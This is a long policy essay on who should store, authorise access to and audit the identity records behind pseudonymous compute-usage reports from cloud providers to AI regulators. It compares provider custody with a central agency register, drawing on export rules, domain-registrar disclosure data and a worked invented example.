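# Who should hold the key to unmask cloud compute customers

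## What there is to unmask, and what the key does

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together. The chips and the buildings that house them cost so much that many AI developers rent computing over a network from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google. The provider therefore knows who runs very large computing jobs, and governments would like to know too. Under a proposal called pseudonymous reporting, the provider would tell a regulator how much computing a customer used, but would give a code (the pseudonym) instead of the customer's name. A separate identity record would link the code to the customer's name, address and payment details. Unmasking means using that record to reveal the legal identity behind the code, and the hard part is deciding who should be able to do it.

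### How a company rents chips, and what the provider learns

A customer who wants a large cluster first says what it should consist of: how many machines, with which chips, for how long. The provider sets the hardware aside and bills for the time. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud providers could help regulators, describe billing periods that run from seconds to months. The bill is enough to estimate how much computing the customer could have done:

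operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilisation

A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, at a utilisation (the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice) of 34%. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, so those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is somewhat above the threshold. This calculation gives an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have split the time among several.

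The provider also has ordinary account details: the customer's name, billing address, card or bank details, the internet addresses from which people log in, and the devices they use. It monitors power draw and network traffic to keep the cluster healthy, but it does not normally see the customer's code, training data or model. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) adds that a provider would probably have to take the customer's word for facts such as past security breaches.

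Some of this information is much more reliable than the rest. Customers can hardly alter the billing data on hardware and hours, according to Heim and colleagues, but they can fake much of what identifies them. Seferis and Fist (2026) write in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers must already keep track of identity verification. Egan and Heim (2023) had found no duty on US providers to verify anyone in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, and recording a name when someone opens an account is much weaker than checking it. Unmasking reveals only what the provider has on record, so if a customer signed up through a shell company, the regulator learns only that company's name.

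*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) distinguishes usage and transaction data, in which it includes identity and payment details, from the content that customers store or process in the cloud. An unmasking key reveals only a customer's name, which belongs to the first category, and gives no further access to the customer's code, data or model.

### Why governments want the name

Allison and Triolo trace the American interest to three worries: hackers renting US servers for attacks, Chinese firms getting round the export controls on advanced chips, and the safety of the most capable AI models. The second worry arose because companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Egan and Heim add a more cooperative motive, that a government needs to know who the frontier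 developers are before it can talk to them about risk. Heim and colleagues also want records to establish, after an accident, who built the system that failed.

These purposes require names at different times, and some do not require them at all. A ministry that wants to know how much AI computing takes place in its country can work from totals. Export controls depend on who the customer is, so somebody must check the name before the customer gets access, and a code in a later report would come too late. Accident investigators need one name, after the accident. Pseudonymous reporting works best for these investigations and for cases in which a regulator sees an odd pattern in the figures and wants to ask the customer about it.

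### A code in place of the name

Seferis and Fist come closest to a worked proposal. They address compute structuring, which means splitting one big training run so that each piece stays under a reporting threshold. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, and would have those providers report large jobs to a central body using "customer identifiers instead of legal names".

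One line of such a report might give a customer code, a provider, 6,000 chips, 28 days and 5 × 10^24 operations. That is a twentieth of 10^26, so a regulator who looked only for single jobs above 10^26 would miss it. Seferis and Fist therefore suggest a much lower first threshold, around 10^24. Their method flags every job that could be training, based on its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. It then adds up each customer's flagged jobs, including jobs that run side by side and exchange data. Twenty such jobs under one code reach 10^26 and go forward for inspection, and nobody needs the customer's name before that point.

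Adding up across providers works only if each customer has the same code at all of them. If each provider invents its own codes, a developer with accounts at three providers looks like three small customers. Seferis and Fist leave open who would issue common codes, and that choice affects who can unmask customers. If a central office issued them, it would know who every customer is. The providers could instead compute each code from something they all have, such as a company registration number, using a fixed scrambling formula. But company registers are public, so a regulator who knew the formula could run every company's registration number through it and see which one produced a given code. Mixing a secret number into the formula would prevent outsiders from doing this, but anyone who held the secret could still unmask every customer, whether or not the designers meant to create such a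 key.

A pseudonym also gives less protection than anonymity. Very few organisations can pay for 60,000 chips, so an informed reader of the reports might guess who the largest customers are from the quantities alone. The code probably protects mid-sized customers better than the largest ones.

No scheme of this kind appears to be in force anywhere, although a national scheme outside the US and Europe could be absent from the English-language literature. The evidence is fairly good for the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) classes audits of the computing that providers supply to each customer as "novel", meaning that export-control officials do not yet use them. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have put names in the reports, and the rule of November 2026 has chip suppliers ask whether the customers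 of foreign data centres come from restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Neither rule relies on pseudonyms. The European Union's AI Act sets a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, but the passage quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) applies it to a model and its training and does not mention cloud customers. More generally, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that usage data stays with each provider and that nobody pools it.

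Other proposals don't use pseudonyms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have providers log all use under verified identities and let regulators inspect the logs. The argument against pseudonyms is that they add complexity and delay. Whether to use them anyway depends on how much harm could come from disclosing customers' names.

### What a name gives away

When a regulator asks for a customer's name, it already has months of dates, chip counts and operations recorded under one code. Unmasking links all of that to a known organisation, along with every later report until somebody changes the code. A single disclosure reveals so much because the customer keeps the same code across reports, which also lets the regulator add up the customer's jobs.

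A company's combined record can show a competitor that it has begun a large training run, how big the run is and roughly when it will finish. When a research group that has never rented more than a few hundred chips suddenly takes ten thousand, anyone reading the record learns something about where its work is going. If the customer is a defence contractor, a foreign intelligence service could infer a military project from the same figures. A thief can also learn whom to attack from the customer's name, and where to attack if the provider's name is known too. Heim and colleagues describe frontier models as highly attractive to cyber attackers, because a stolen model is worth so much.

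However, much of the information is already public. OpenAI is known to have worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. Heim and colleagues also point out that data protection law protects companies less than individuals. The argument for secrecy therefore rests more on trade secrets and security than on personal privacy, and more on the timing and size of computing jobs than on who a provider's customers are. The argument is stronger when the regulator is foreign. Allison and Triolo report that a group of French AI experts warned President Macron about privacy and trade secrets under the American plans, and Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gives them.

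### Customer 217: an invented example

An invented case helps compare the possible arrangements. Six cloud providers have 50 large customers each, and no customer uses more than one provider, so the regulator's files contain 300 codes. (A threshold of 10^26 operations would cover far fewer customers, so the example assumes a lower one.) Customer 217's reported computing has grown tenfold in two months, and no developer has declared a training run that would explain it. The regulator asks who customer 217 is.

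Answering takes four kinds of work, and the word "key" blurs them together.

- Storing. Somebody keeps the identity records. The custodian is whoever has them or, if they are encrypted, whoever has the key that decrypts them. One body can keep the encrypted file and another the decryption key, and then neither can name customer 217 alone.
- Authorising. Somebody decides whether the regulator's reason is good enough. This authoriser need not hold any data: a judge can sign an order without ever touching the database.
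- Carrying out. Somebody looks up the code, decrypts the entry if necessary and passes on the name. This will usually be a technician or a compliance officer.
- Auditing. Somebody checks afterwards that each look-up had an authorisation and that the name went only to people entitled to it. The auditor needs a log that the technician cannot edit, but does not need to see the names.

If the custodian stores the records in a readable database, the technician can look up customer 217 without the authoriser's consent, even though the rules require it. If the records are encrypted and the authoriser controls the decryption key, the technician cannot read them without the authoriser's help.

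Cloud providers already divide the work in this way. Heim and colleagues describe providers that keep customer information themselves, release it to governments under a warrant or some other legal authority, and audit which employees have opened customer data. Where the law requires a warrant, the provider stores the customer's name, a court authorises its release, and the provider's staff release it. The provider also does much of the auditing. Moving the records to an agency would change only who stores them. Someone who proposes to "give the key to the government" may mean this, or that an agency should decide when to open the records, or both.

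The power to unmask customers can be misused in three ways that call for different defences. Capture occurs when a custodian or authoriser comes to serve a political, commercial or institutional interest instead of its mandate, as when an official approves the request about customer 217 because a minister wants to help that customer's competitor. Insider abuse is unauthorised use of the power by someone with legitimate access to it, such as a database administrator who looks up customer 217 and sells the name. Compromise occurs when an outsider gains the custodian's records, key or ability to unmask, whether or not anyone notices. A sound log should expose the administrator's lookup. It will show nothing irregular in the minister's case, because the authorisation is genuine, and it may contain no entry if a foreign service has copied the whole file from a backup.

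Each arrangement has to answer four questions about customer 217:

1. Who must agree before the regulator learns the name?
2. How long does it take, from the request to the answer?
3. How many of the 300 names does one theft expose?
4. Who would notice misuse?

The answers constrain each other. If each provider keeps its own list, a thief who breaks into one of them gets 50 names, whereas a single central list would expose all 300. But a regulator can search the central list faster when it does not know which provider to ask. Requiring another person to agree makes corrupt or careless unmasking harder, but also slows honest unmasking. How long a regulator can wait depends on why it is asking. After an accident, a delay of a few weeks may do little harm. If the regulator wants to speak to customer 217 before a 90-day training run ends, and the growth took two months to show up in the reports,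 it has about 30 days left.

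## The cloud provider keeps the names

The simplest arrangement changes very little. Each cloud provider keeps storing its customers' identity records, reports large jobs to the regulator under codes instead of names, and looks up a name when it receives a valid demand. The provider needs the names anyway to bill customers and chase unpaid invoices. If an agency or an independent custodian held them too, they would exist in two places, and a thief could target whichever was less secure.

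Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year and that break-ins are independent. In the invented example, where six providers hold 50 names each, the chance that at least one list is stolen in a given year is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%, and the average loss is 6 × 0.05 × 50 = 15 names a year. The chance that all six lists are stolen in the same year is about one in 64 million. A single central list would also lose 15 names a year on average (0.05 × 300), but it would have a 5% chance each year of losing all 300 at once.

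Spreading the names across providers makes small thefts more likely and a complete theft very unlikely, but the average number of names stolen each year stays the same. If a government adds a central list to the records that providers keep anyway, a name is safe only if neither the provider nor the government is breached, and the average rises to 300 × (1 − 0.95²), or about 29 names a year.

The assumption that break-ins are independent is weak, because the six providers may run the same software and a capable attacker may target a whole industry, as the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon did with American telephone companies. Heim and colleagues think careful providers and customers can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but that their defences are almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They also found that providers already share customer records with other companies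 to prevent fraud, and with outside vendors for marketing. A pseudonym would give customers little protection if the marketing department could still send out the customer list, so the rules would also have to restrict how the provider itself uses the names.

### Checks borrowed from the banks

The idea of using cloud providers in this way comes largely from laws that make banks identify their customers and report suspicious ones. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for providers of very large amounts of computing. A provider would track each customer's total use, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of a threshold, and complete its identity checks before the customer crossed it. It would collect proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors, and identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It would then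 compare all this with government registers. The provider would keep these records and report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile, such as companies that were on an export blacklist or had unclear funding.

Heim and colleagues developed the provider's role further a year later, suggesting that regulators could get high-level usage figures on request while the provider kept the detailed records confidential unless an enforcement case or a court needed them. If there were credible evidence that somebody had trained a powerful model without reporting it, the regulator could ask providers to check, much as a tax office audits selected taxpayers. Pseudonyms would fit easily into this scheme, with the codes in the usage figures and the names in the confidential records.

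Avellar and Grunewald describe the most concrete version so far, the compute provisioning audit. The provider groups its allocation logs and billing records under an identifier for each customer, calculates how many operations each customer could have performed, and checks the sum against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year it sends the totals to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium because a sophisticated customer could evade it.

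A half-yearly report would be too slow for some purposes. A developer could start a 90-day training run just after one reporting period closed and finish about three months before the next one closed. The regulator would learn about customer 217 only after the model existed. Monthly reports would solve this with little extra work, because providers already have the figures.

Getting providers to keep good records at all is harder. Egan and Heim recall that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Cloud providers have a similar temptation, since a thorough identity check may drive away a large customer and the revenue it brings. Avellar and Grunewald describe the same problem among chip exporters, whom American guidance forbids to "self-blind", or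 avoid learning things that would oblige them to act.

### Customers who use several providers

If each provider keeps its own customers' names, common codes are hard to issue, because no provider can tell on its own that a customer also rents elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits would probably need an information-sharing platform, like those banks use against fraud, to catch customers who spread their work across providers. Egan and Heim had pointed out that American competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, although US authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber-threat information would be unlikely to raise concerns.

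They suggest private set intersection, which lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, provider A turns each customer's registration number x into a scrambled value H(x), raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result to provider B, which raises it to its own secret power b. The providers then swap roles for B's list. Because (H(x)^a)^b equals (H(x)^b)^a, a company that rents from both providers produces the same final value on both lists. The providers can then give that company one code, and the regulator can add up its jobs without learning its name.

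The technique hides the customers that only one provider has, but a match tells each provider that its customer also rents from a competitor. A dishonest provider could also add a company that is not its customer to its list to find out whether that company rents from the competitor. An auditor would have to check that the lists contained only real customers, and would need to see names to do so. Leaving the names entirely with the providers is therefore easiest if the regulator does not need to add up jobs across them.

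### The request for customer 217

In the invented example no customer uses more than one provider, and the report shows which provider customer 217 rents from. Unmasking could then go like this:

1. The regulator sends that provider a demand with the code, the reason for the request and the legal power it relies on.
2. The provider's lawyers confirm that the demand really came from the regulator and that the law covers it. They may ask for more detail, or refuse.
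3. A compliance officer looks up the code in a file that few employees can open, and the system logs the look-up.
4. The provider sends the name and registered address to the regulator, and tells the customer unless the law forbids it.
5. If the name belongs to a shell company, the regulator asks for the owners and payment details.

The look-up takes minutes. The second step accounts for almost all of the delay and almost all of the protection. If the provider may refuse, it is both custodian and authoriser, and the regulator cannot learn the name without its consent. If the law obliges the provider to answer a valid order, it is only the custodian, and customer 217's protection depends on whoever issues the order. Heim and colleagues mostly have this version in mind.

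One theft exposes 50 names in either version. Misuse is harder to notice, because the provider writes the log, employs the people who appear in it and usually audits it. An employee could sell names to outsiders, as bribed support staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase did with customer data, and the regulator would have no way to see it.

### What domain-name registrars have done

Domain names provide data on the first version, in which separate private companies both store the names and decide whether to disclose them. Anyone could once look up who had registered a website's address. After European data protection law tightened in 2018, registrars, the companies that sell these addresses, hid most of the names. In November 2023 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, began piloting its Registration Data Request Service, which passes requests for hidden names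 to the registrars. Registrars joined voluntarily and, as CircleID (2024) explains, they alone decided whether to disclose names under the applicable law.

In two years the service handled more than 3,700 requests, according to ICANN (2026). Registrars approved 26%, denied 55%, and for the remaining 19% either disclosed part of the data or pointed out that it was already public. Many requests never reached a registrar. Up to June 2025, ICANN's *RDRS Standing Committee Findings Report* (2025) counted 15,868 look-ups of domains that the service could cover. In 7,812 of these (49%), the registrar had not joined. A compute-reporting law could avoid this by making participation compulsory, so these failures reflect voluntary participation more than private custody.

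The differences between registrars are more relevant. Tucows' *Tiered Access update* reports that Tucows, a large registrar, received 116 requests in the last four months of 2025, granting 60% and denying 6%. In the first three months of 2026 it granted 80% of 118 requests, its highest rate so far, according to OpenSRS (2026), the blog of one of its brands. Part of the gap between these rates and ICANN's 26% comes from how the two count requests. Tucows asks for missing details and lists a request as abandoned if nobody replies, whereas registrars in ICANN's service could record such a request as a denial. ICANN's *Registration Data Request Service Usage Metrics* (2024) lists 269 requests that were incomplete or went unanswered when the registrar asked for more, and 253 in which the law barred disclosure. Tucows also gets most of its requests from police and litigators, while law enforcement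 sent only 16% of the requests in ICANN's service.

Even so, some of the difference is probably real. Several commenters on the committee's report complained that registrars decided inconsistently and did not explain how they reviewed requests. Whether someone can get a name may therefore depend on which company holds it. If cloud providers held the names of compute customers, a developer could choose a provider partly for its reputation for resisting regulators.

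Response times have also varied. *It now takes TWO WEEKS to get a Whois record with RDRS* (Murphy, 2024) reported that approvals took an average of 14.09 days in April 2024, compared with 6.73 days since the service began. ICANN's table for that month could be read with the two figures reversed, but Murphy's reading fits the earlier months, none of which averaged more than seven days. By March 2025, an approval took 3.3 days and a denial just over a week, according to the trade news site Domain Incite. Registrars had few requests to handle by then. Murphy (2025) counted 91 that month, the fewest up to that time, after Tucows and others had left the service.

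Customer 217's regulator has about 30 days before the training run ends, so a two-week wait would leave it about two weeks to act. If the provider refused after a week and approved a second request two weeks later, the regulator would have nine days left. These waits are averages, though, and a provider that wanted to protect a valuable customer could take much longer than the average registrar.

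Oversight of the registrars has been light. The pilot had no formal audits, kept no logs for individual users and did not verify who was asking. The committee wants any permanent system to include audits. Registrars also have duties outside the pilot when somebody asks them for hidden data, and ICANN can investigate complaints about them. ICANN's *gTLD Registration Data Disclosure Requirements Post‑Registration Data Policy* (2026) records 77 complaints in the seven months to March 2026. ICANN closed 47 as out of scope, and 26 led to an investigation of a registrar. The ICANN Business Constituency's *BC Comment on RDRS Policy Alignment Analysis* (2025) finds the service marginally helpful for routing requests but unproven as a way of getting data. The constituency's members want the names themselves, so their dissatisfaction does not show that registrars refused too often.

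Cloud providers would probably refuse a compute regulator much less often than registrars refuse the requests they receive. Registrars get requests from thousands of strangers, many of them trademark lawyers with no power to compel an answer, while a compute regulator would be a single known body with legal authority.

### When the provider has a stake in the answer

A cloud provider may care a great deal who customer 217 is, whereas registrars seldom care who owns a particular domain. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all had close partnerships with leading AI developers, and Google builds competing models itself. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission and the UK Competition and Markets Authority were looking into such relationships. They expected their own proposals to have little effect on competition, since these would apply only to a few providers and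 to customers spending tens of millions of dollars or more. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about regulatory burden, but it doesn't address the risk that a provider could use its control over disclosure to help one developer against another.

The provider already knows its customers' names, but it learns something from each demand to unmask one. When the regulator asks about customer 217, the provider learns that the regulator finds that customer's computing unusual. It can warn the customer if it has invested in it, or use the information to its own advantage if the two compete. It can also contest every demand about a partner and immediately answer those about a rival, giving a plausible legal reason each time.

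The conflict is sharpest when customer 217 is the provider's own AI laboratory. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal, so the laboratory would need a code like any other customer. But then the company under inquiry would also store the record, judge the demand and write the log.

A law could reduce favouritism by setting one deadline for all demands and letting an outside auditor compare how the provider treated partners and rivals. Egan and Heim also suggest spot checks and rewards for employees who report violations. They warn that providers understand the technology much better than a new regulator would, and that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture. Even with these measures, the demand itself would still give the provider advance notice. That is a strong reason to have somebody else keep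 the record for customers in which the provider has a stake.

### False requests

Criminals have also obtained customer data from technology companies by posing as police officers in an emergency, because companies sometimes answer such requests without waiting for a court order. Tucows' experience suggests that the label "urgent" is a poor guide to whether a request is urgent. In the last four months of 2025, it received four requests with that label, all about fraud investigations that did not meet its definition, and one request that met the definition but lacked the label.

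Compute providers could fairly easily guard against someone impersonating their national regulator. Six companies and one agency can agree on a single channel, signed messages, and a call back to a known official before anyone releases a name. Verifying requesters was much harder for ICANN's service, which had more than 13,700 requester accounts by the end of the pilot. The committee now recommends authenticating particular groups, starting with law enforcement.

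Foreign requests are more difficult. About 85% of the police requests that Tucows receives come from outside the four countries where it has offices, and it takes extra care with these because the legal requirements may be quite different. A cloud provider with customers worldwide would face the same problem if many governments adopted compute reporting. Its staff would have to recognise the officials and laws of dozens of countries, and a forger could pose as an official from the country they knew least about.

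## The regulating agency holds the names

If the agency that reads the compute reports also holds the identity records, it can unmask a customer without asking the cloud provider. Each provider would send the agency a customer's identity record once, when the customer first crossed the reporting threshold. A registry office inside the agency would file the record and issue a code, which every provider would use for that customer. The agency's analysts would see only codes, and only the registry office could turn a code back into a name.

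This arrangement makes it easy to give a customer the same code across providers. Suppose a developer runs 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three providers, so that each provider sees less than half of 10^26. The registry office receives three records with the same company registration number and issues one code, so the analysts see a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The office can also compare owners, so it could link three shell companies that declared the same owner. To make these links themselves, providers would have to exchange customer data with their competitors.

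The agency can also act within hours, because it doesn't have to wait for outside lawyers to review a demand. The provider doesn't find out that the agency is looking into a customer, which is a large advantage when the customer is the provider's own AI laboratory or a company it has invested in. Staff with security clearances can compare the name with intelligence that providers aren't allowed to see, such as a report that a trading company buys for a foreign army. The head of the agency answers to a legislature that can question her, cut her budget or change the law, while a provider's compliance officer answers to an employer.

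The main drawback is that a central list gives thieves a target in addition to the providers' own records. Government systems can be breached too, as happened at the FBI in 2026.

### The American proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to give the government the names of some foreign customers. Providers would have had to identify all their foreign customers, but would have kept most of that information themselves. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), along with details of the training run.

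Without pseudonyms, the department would have learned the customer's name from the first report, before anyone had a reason for suspicion. The proposal did not cover American customers, so the department would have learned nothing about them.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have finalized the rule. The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked one, the 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. He left in place his own order of January 2021, which told Commerce to make providers identify foreign customers, so the department could probably revive the identification requirement more easily than the requirement to report training runs.

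### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates cloud customers indirectly, through the chips they use. The bureau (BIS) runs export controls for the Commerce Department. It issued the text as an interim final rule, which took effect when it was published on 19 November, while the public could still comment.

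Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence if it begins to serve such companies on that scale. Data centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days to get one.

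The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". TPP stands for total processing performance, the bureau's measure of a chip's speed:

TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely corrects for this. An Nvidia H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total TPP of 12,000,000 therefore corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate of about 750.

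TPP measures how much hardware a customer can use at once, not how long they use it. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed, 760 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a fiftieth of the 10^26 threshold in the revoked executive order. A customer with 700 H100s would stay below the TPP threshold, but in a year could perform nearly four times as many operations as 760 would in 90 days.

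The threshold also applies to a data centre's restricted customers as a group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts their combined access at one site, or across "linked data centers" that share work as a single pool. Ten Chinese companies with 80 H100s each would therefore take a data centre over the limit. One company with 700 chips at each of two unconnected sites would apparently stay under it, although an agency with a central register could add the two together.

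A chip supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement by choosing not to ask about a data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes a note in the rule that obliges suppliers to "obtain and be able to provide" enough information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier can still clear up the doubt, as Jones Day points out, but it must treat the sale as needing a licence until it does.

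### Which names reach the bureau

Only some of the information that companies must collect under the rule goes to BIS automatically.

- Data centres that serve restricted companies above the threshold must apply for a licence, and the application would presumably name those companies.
- If a restricted company uses the computing only for a commercial recommender system, such as an online shop's product suggestions, nobody needs a licence, but the bureau must receive a report. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists what it contains: the company's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks that were done on it.
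- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. In that case they send BIS monthly reports that identify the parties and their ultimate parents. These reports name the companies that receive the chips and not the customers who later rent time on them.

Everything else stays with the data centres and their suppliers, who must keep records of the customer checks and produce them if asked. Terms for chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, follow the same approach and make the buyer responsible for "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. American rules therefore make companies find out who their customers are and let the agency ask for the records, which is closer to provider custody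 than to a central register. If customer 217 were a Japanese company renting in Japan, with no links to a restricted country, the rule alone would not give BIS its name.

The rule may also spread customer information among private companies. A data centre could in principle give its chip supplier a signed statement that no restricted company owns or controls any of its customers. But a cautious supplier may want evidence, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) expects suppliers and operators to need to know more about their customers' customers. A chip maker could then learn who rents from each data centre it supplies, which is commercially valuable information. A government register would avoid this if it let suppliers ask a yes-or-no question about a data centre without seeing customers' names.

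### More than one decision-maker

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

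So even if a law allowed only BIS to unmask customers, its officials might still take instructions from the Treasury or the White House on whom to unmask. The announcement is only indirect evidence of that risk, because presidents and their staff often direct general policy, and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone told BIS to open a particular company's file. But the same people supervise both general policy and decisions about individual companies unless the law separates the two.

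A statute could name the official who approves each unmasking and forbid other departments and the White House to instruct that official on individual cases. It would also have to list who may receive the name afterwards, since a department that can't order an unmasking may still get the name by asking for it. The announcement also weakens the argument that the agency answers to a legislature. If a committee summoned the head of BIS to explain the November rule, it would be questioning someone whose bureau says it didn't write the rule.

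### Different conditions for different users

Other bodies will want to use a central register once it exists. On 1 December 2026, for example, Malaysia's trade minister told parliament that officials "do not even know who is importing these chips". The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. A foreign government could as easily ask who rents the chips.

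One way to handle such requests is to write separate conditions into law for each kind of user. The United States did this for a register of company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 told the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, to collect the names of the people who own or control companies. The Act and FinCEN's access rule of December 2023 set these conditions:

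- A federal agency that works on national security, intelligence or law enforcement may search the register itself. It must certify that it needs the information for that work and give specific reasons why the information is relevant.
- State and local police must also have a court's authorisation to seek the information for an investigation.
- A bank may ask only about a company whose identity it has a legal duty to check, and only if that company consents. It receives that company's record and cannot browse the rest.
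- A foreign government must send its request through a US federal agency, normally under a treaty or similar agreement.

Each government agency that uses the register must record who asked for what and why, and audit its own use every year. Anyone who knowingly discloses or uses the information without authorisation faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, with higher limits in aggravated cases.

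A compute register could adopt most of FinCEN's model. A local police force would need a judge's approval to learn who customer 217 is, and Malaysia would have to go through the State Department or a similar intermediary. Cloud providers might use the register as banks use FinCEN's, to check a new customer with that customer's consent. But the conditions are lightest for federal agencies, which are the most likely to want compute customers' names. No judge or other outsider approves their searches in advance, so the model protects customer 217 well from local police but much less well from the national government.

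The access conditions now apply to a much smaller register, because in March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. The duty had covered more than 30 million companies. It now applies only to companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state, and they need not report owners who are US persons. A compute regulator that unmasked a customer and found a Delaware shell company could no longer expect FinCEN's register to show who was behind it. The regulator would need to collect ownership details itself, through the cloud providers.

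FinCEN made this change by an interim rule, without a new act of Congress, and a later Treasury could reverse it the same way. An agency would probably have similar discretion to narrow or expand a compute register. One administration could exempt most customers, and the next could use the names for purposes that nobody had discussed when the providers first submitted them.

### The request for customer 217

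With all 300 identity records in the agency's registry office, the unmasking could go like this:

1. An analyst files a request with customer 217's code, the reason and the legal purpose.
2. A senior official outside her team approves the request, rejects it or asks for more detail.
3. A registry officer decrypts that single entry, and the system records the look-up in a log that neither he nor the analyst can edit.
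4. The analyst receives the name and the declared owners. Colleagues with security clearances compare them with export blacklists and intelligence reports.
5. The agency contacts the customer, or asks the provider for payment details if the name belongs to a shell company.

This could take a few hours in an urgent case and perhaps two or three days in a routine one. The agency would have nearly all of the remaining 30 days to talk to the developer, about twice as long as it would have at the domain-name registrars' April 2024 pace.

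The agency can unmask a customer without the agreement of anyone outside it. One theft from the registry office exposes all 300 names, unless the thief gets only the encrypted file and not the key. Misuse is visible only to those who read the log, who are the agency's own auditors and perhaps an outside inspector. The provider's lawyers might have objected to a weak request, but the provider doesn't know that the agency made one. Customer 217 doesn't know either, unless the law requires the agency to tell it. This secrecy keeps the provider from warning a favoured customer, but it also keeps the two parties with the most reason to complain from learning about the request.

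### When the agency authorises itself

The main objection to this arrangement is that the agency that wants a name also decides whether it may have it. This would be a problem even if every official were honest. An official who refuses to unmask customer 217 will have to explain why if the customer turns out to be building something dangerous, but hardly anyone will ever know if the agency unmasks a harmless company. Officials therefore have good reason to approve doubtful requests.

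An agency can also interpret its own powers broadly, and the November rule is an example. BIS had earlier advised companies that supplying computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale, BIS then supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The bill did not become law, but BIS issued the rule anyway. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule.

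BIS also reinterpreted an older control on chips for Chinese companies. Holland & Knight quote the bureau as saying that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to shipments in which such a company is the recipient or end user. The bureau now says that it also covers cases where a restricted company rents more than half of a data centre's computing, and that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about such earlier arrangements "significant but contestable".

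BIS may be right on both points. Companies can at least dispute its reading, because the rule is public and they can comment on it or go to court. If an official stretched the legal grounds for unmasking customer 217, the decision would be in a confidential file, so law firms could not publish an analysis of it.

People who want the agency to hold the names usually reply that it can divide the work internally. The registry office could have its own head, who does not supervise the analysts and whose promotion doesn't depend on them, and encryption could stop the analysts from browsing the names. This would protect customers well against a curious or careless analyst, but would do little against a minister or agency head who is in charge of both offices and wants the name.

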